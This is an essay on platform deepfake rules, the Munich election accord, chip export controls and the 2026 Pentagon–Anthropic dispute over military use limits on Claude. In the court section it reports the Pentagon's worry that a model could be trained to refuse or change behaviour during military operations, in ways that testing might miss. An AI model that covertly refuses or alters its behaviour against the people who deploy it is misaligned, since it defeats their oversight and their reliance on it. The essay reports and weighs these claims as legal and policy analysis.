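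Twitter's rule followed on 4 February and covered edited media of every kind. Roth and Achuthan, who announced it for the company, said Twitter would ask whether someone had significantly altered or fabricated the media, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to threaten public safety or cause serious harm. Twitter might label a post or reduce its visibility based on the first two questions, but would generally remove it only if serious harm was likely.

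Twitter's rule is closer to the memos than Facebook's. It covers both AI fakes and simpler edits, considers context and harm, and allows Twitter to warn people before they share a post. Facebook's rule depends on whether AI was used, although Danks and Parker had based their removal test on harm and consent. Their test would probably have allowed Facebook to remove the Pelosi video.

The resemblance doesn't prove influence, however. Twitter credited more than 6,500 public responses and a group of experts it did not name. The best evidence of a link concerns Facebook, whose rule is less like the memos. According to Kern, Facebook told Representative Adam Schiff in July 2019 that it had consulted 50 experts and taken part in a panel hosted by Carnegie. It is unclear from Kern's report whether the panel was one of the private meetings, or what Facebook learned there.

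Both companies also had other reasons to act. Slides from Facebook's *Product Policy Forum* (2019) show that the company had put a manipulated-media policy on its agenda on 21 May 2019, the day before the Pelosi video appeared. Schiff wrote to the companies that summer. In October, two senators urged 11 companies to develop industry standards, according to *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Carnegie's claim to have "informed" the policies is plausible, but it would be true even if a company had listened to the advice and rejected most of it.

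### The case for and against meeting in private

In private meetings, platforms can discuss how they miss fakes without informing the people who make them. Competitors may also be more willing to compare plans in private before they have committed to a policy. Twitter learned from its public survey that nearly nine in ten respondents accepted warning labels, but not what Facebook intended to do.

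Because the meetings were private, voters cannot see who shaped rules on what they may watch and share before an election. They cannot tell whether a civil society group objected to Facebook's narrow definition, or whether anyone from Facebook defended it. Carnegie could have disclosed more without naming anyone. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021), the Partnership on AI consulted ten people in three hour-long workshops. The paper reports how many participants came from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work, and includes the conclusions.

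Private agreements also don't bind anyone. Bickert told Congress that Facebook agreed with experts who wanted a consistent approach across platforms. But within a month, Facebook and Twitter had published rules that differed on whether a fake had to involve AI.

### From the 2020 election to the Munich accord

Deepfakes played only a small part in the 2020 election. Charlet and Citron (2019), in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes*, had warned that within months it might be impossible to tell real videos from fake ones. There is little reason to credit the meetings or the new rules with preventing this. Bickert said in January 2020 that deepfakes were still relatively rare, and Bateman noted that simpler fakes were better proven and sometimes easier to make.

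A simpler fake did test the rules that summer. Another video of Pelosi with slurred speech drew more than two million views. TikTok, Twitter and YouTube removed it after CNN asked about it, while Facebook labelled it "partly false" and left it up, according to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*. Twitter had moved closer to YouTube's position since 2019, but the platforms still disagreed about a video almost the same as the one from that year. Facebook was following its own published policy.

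In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a public, voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference on AI fakes that deceive voters. They promised "reasonable precautions" and said they would try to detect and label such material and share best practices (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). They did not promise to remove anything. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the accord was not meant to put every company in "a straitjacket".

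The accord improved on Carnegie's meetings in that the public knew who had signed and what they had promised. But the promises were so vague that a company could claim to have kept them while doing very little. X signed after Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. The platforms also could not stop fakes that spread elsewhere. A month before the accord, phone calls using a clone of President Biden's voice had discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

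The later conduct of Meta, which owns Facebook, gives little reason to rely on such promises. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Under the 2020 policy, fact-checkers' ratings had triggered the warnings and the downranking for crude fakes like the Pelosi video. Neither that policy nor the Munich accord required Meta to keep the programme.

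## National security and the government's claim on AI

Companies made most of the decisions about faked election videos, but Weber and Stanton wanted governments to do much more on economic growth and national security. After rejecting the idea of a policy-free internet, they explained in their October 2019 question-and-answer piece why states would want to control AI and how they could do it.

Weber and Stanton argued first that machine learning can raise productivity. Building a car or checking a skin cell for cancer takes thousands of steps, and machine learning can predict which changes to those steps would improve the result. Countries that are good at this may grow faster, and an early lead may help them get further ahead. AI also has military and intelligence uses, so governments have two reasons to keep it from rivals. Weber and Stanton doubted that anyone could stop the basic science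 from spreading. But AI products also require data, specialised chips and a small number of very talented people, and a state can stop some of these from crossing its border.

### What a government can control

Weber and Stanton thought a government could restrict data exports, limit access to specialised hardware and use visa rules to restrict the movement of the best researchers. It could also encourage or discourage markets for particular AI products. If national security required it, the government could move some technologies from the private sector into the public and defence sectors, which they cautioned was possible "though not easy or cheap".

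In their August 2019 article on the machine learning value chain, Stanton and her colleagues observed that states increasingly considered data and certain chips to be strategic assets. A 2017 Chinese law required foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data in China, which made it hard for them to use the data to serve anyone else. The US government's committee on foreign investment had blocked a Chinese investor from buying a leading American chipmaker. The official reason was national security, but Stanton and her colleagues pointed out that the decision could also protect America's commercial position.

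Chips were a promising target for Washington partly because American companies dominated sales of the two kinds that mattered most for training algorithms. These were graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which customers can reconfigure after buying them. According to the article, American companies sold 96 percent of all FPGAs in 2016 and every GPU in 2017 and 2018. Washington could give orders to these companies, but it depended on factories abroad, since Taiwan, South Korea and China made about 80 percent of both kinds of chip in 2016, with Taiwan alone making about 60 percent of the world's output.

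Weber and Stanton also gave a reason for restraint. They feared that poor countries could no longer grow rich through cheap manufacturing, and that countries left behind might "disrupt or attack the leaders rather than try to compete". They urged policymakers to find a new formula for economic development. But a chip ban is meant to leave a rival behind, and they did not say how a government should weigh development against the advantage it gets from restricting exports.

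### Chip exports in 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and has had to extend those restrictions. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's most advanced processors could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. For example, a data centre in a third country could legally buy the chips and sell most of its computing time to a company in Beijing, which could then train a model on them without bringing them into China.

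The Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chip exports on 16 November 2026. It restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It also requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported.

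Enforcing the rule will be harder than stopping a shipment, because officials need to know who a foreign data centre's customers are and how much computing they buy. Since 2024, the government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into whether foreign companies diverted chips to China. The administration is divided about how strict to be. ChinaTechNews reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the issue in the White House Situation Room. Weber and Stanton claimed only that states could partly contain pieces of the value chain, and the gap in controls on rented computing supports that limited claim.

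### Google and Project Maven

The two 2019 texts describe what states can do, but do not address whether a company should accept military contracts. Neither mentions Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Stanton's call for cooperation on AI safety in military systems concerned accidents and does not settle the question either, so her view of Maven cannot be inferred from these sources.

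In June 2018, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. Robert Work, who had launched Maven as deputy defence secretary, said the protesters had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves" and hoped other companies would not follow Google. By then he worked for WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that helped technology companies sell to the government, according to The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon*. This gave him a financial interest in the outcome but doesn't make his argument wrong.

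After the protest, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the promise from its website in February 2025. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so companies had not abandoned the Pentagon as Work had feared.

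### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused those terms, although it did not oppose military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its contracts allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

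On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

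Of everything in the dispute, the second threat came closest to Weber and Stanton's last lever. It would have left Claude in private ownership while the government dictated the terms, which is cheaper than building a public version. But Hegseth had said at the meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which made it harder to argue that Claude was essential. When the deadline passed, he chose the label. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

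Weber and Stanton did not foresee this kind of conflict. They worried about the government leaving the technology sector alone and about AI reaching foreign rivals. In 2026 an American company was willing to sell to its own military but wanted a say in how the military used the product. The government responded with a power that Congress had created to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

The government also restricted who could use Anthropic's models. In June 2026, Fortune reported that the company had disabled two of them, Fable and Mythos, after the government barred it from giving foreigners access. Weber and Stanton had not included access to finished models in their list of things for governments to control.

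### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the supply chain label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 27 August she struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

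Lin based her ruling largely on how little evidence the Pentagon had. Its whole case was a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed the company about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

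A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

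The judges applied different laws, but they also differed in how willing they were to defer to the Pentagon. Lin's objection only partly answers Katsas's concern about design, because a company that cannot alter a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch an obvious refusal but could miss a rare one. That risk is real, but it applies to every supplier. Anthropic stood out because it openly disagreed with the Pentagon. The majority treated that disagreement as a reason for concern, while Lin treated it as the reason Anthropic was unlawfully punished.

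Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but contractors may use it for other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the company is one of six carrying out the White House Accord.

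### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. According to a Pentagon official, the company's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander facing an attack might have to wait for the company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond the limits, but having to call even occasionally could be dangerous in a war.

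Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government.

The Pentagon also denies wanting to do what Anthropic fears. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. This makes its refusal to put the limits in a contract harder to understand, unless it wanted to stop a company from interpreting them. The law is less clear than Parnell suggested. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may buy personal data from commercial brokers and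 analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law.

Anthropic based its case partly on what Claude can do, saying that it was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, so the legal dispute is about what else the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses its demands. Anthropic warned the appeals court that the ruling would expose other American companies to punishment for such refusals, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

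Anthropic's limits were weaker than both sides' rhetoric implied because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop prohibited uses. This undermines Hegseth's talk of a veto, but it also means the limits would have protected the public only if the Pentagon kept its word.

Google can argue that its competitors accepted the same terms and that refusing would have carried legal and business risks. Anthropic's treatment makes those risks hard to dismiss. Google's agreement states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. OpenAI's contract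 appeared to give a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, though the company had published only part of it.

Google employees who oppose the agreement say that they built general-purpose models that nobody had trained or tested specifically for these uses, and that they cannot check what the military does with them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms "Shameful." Almost 600 employees signed an open letter before the deal, and a colleague later put the number at about a thousand. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

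But they have less power than the Maven protesters had. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. The 2018 protesters got Google to give up a contract, while one DeepMind researcher opposed to the 2026 deal hoped employees could at least get management to commit to more transparency.
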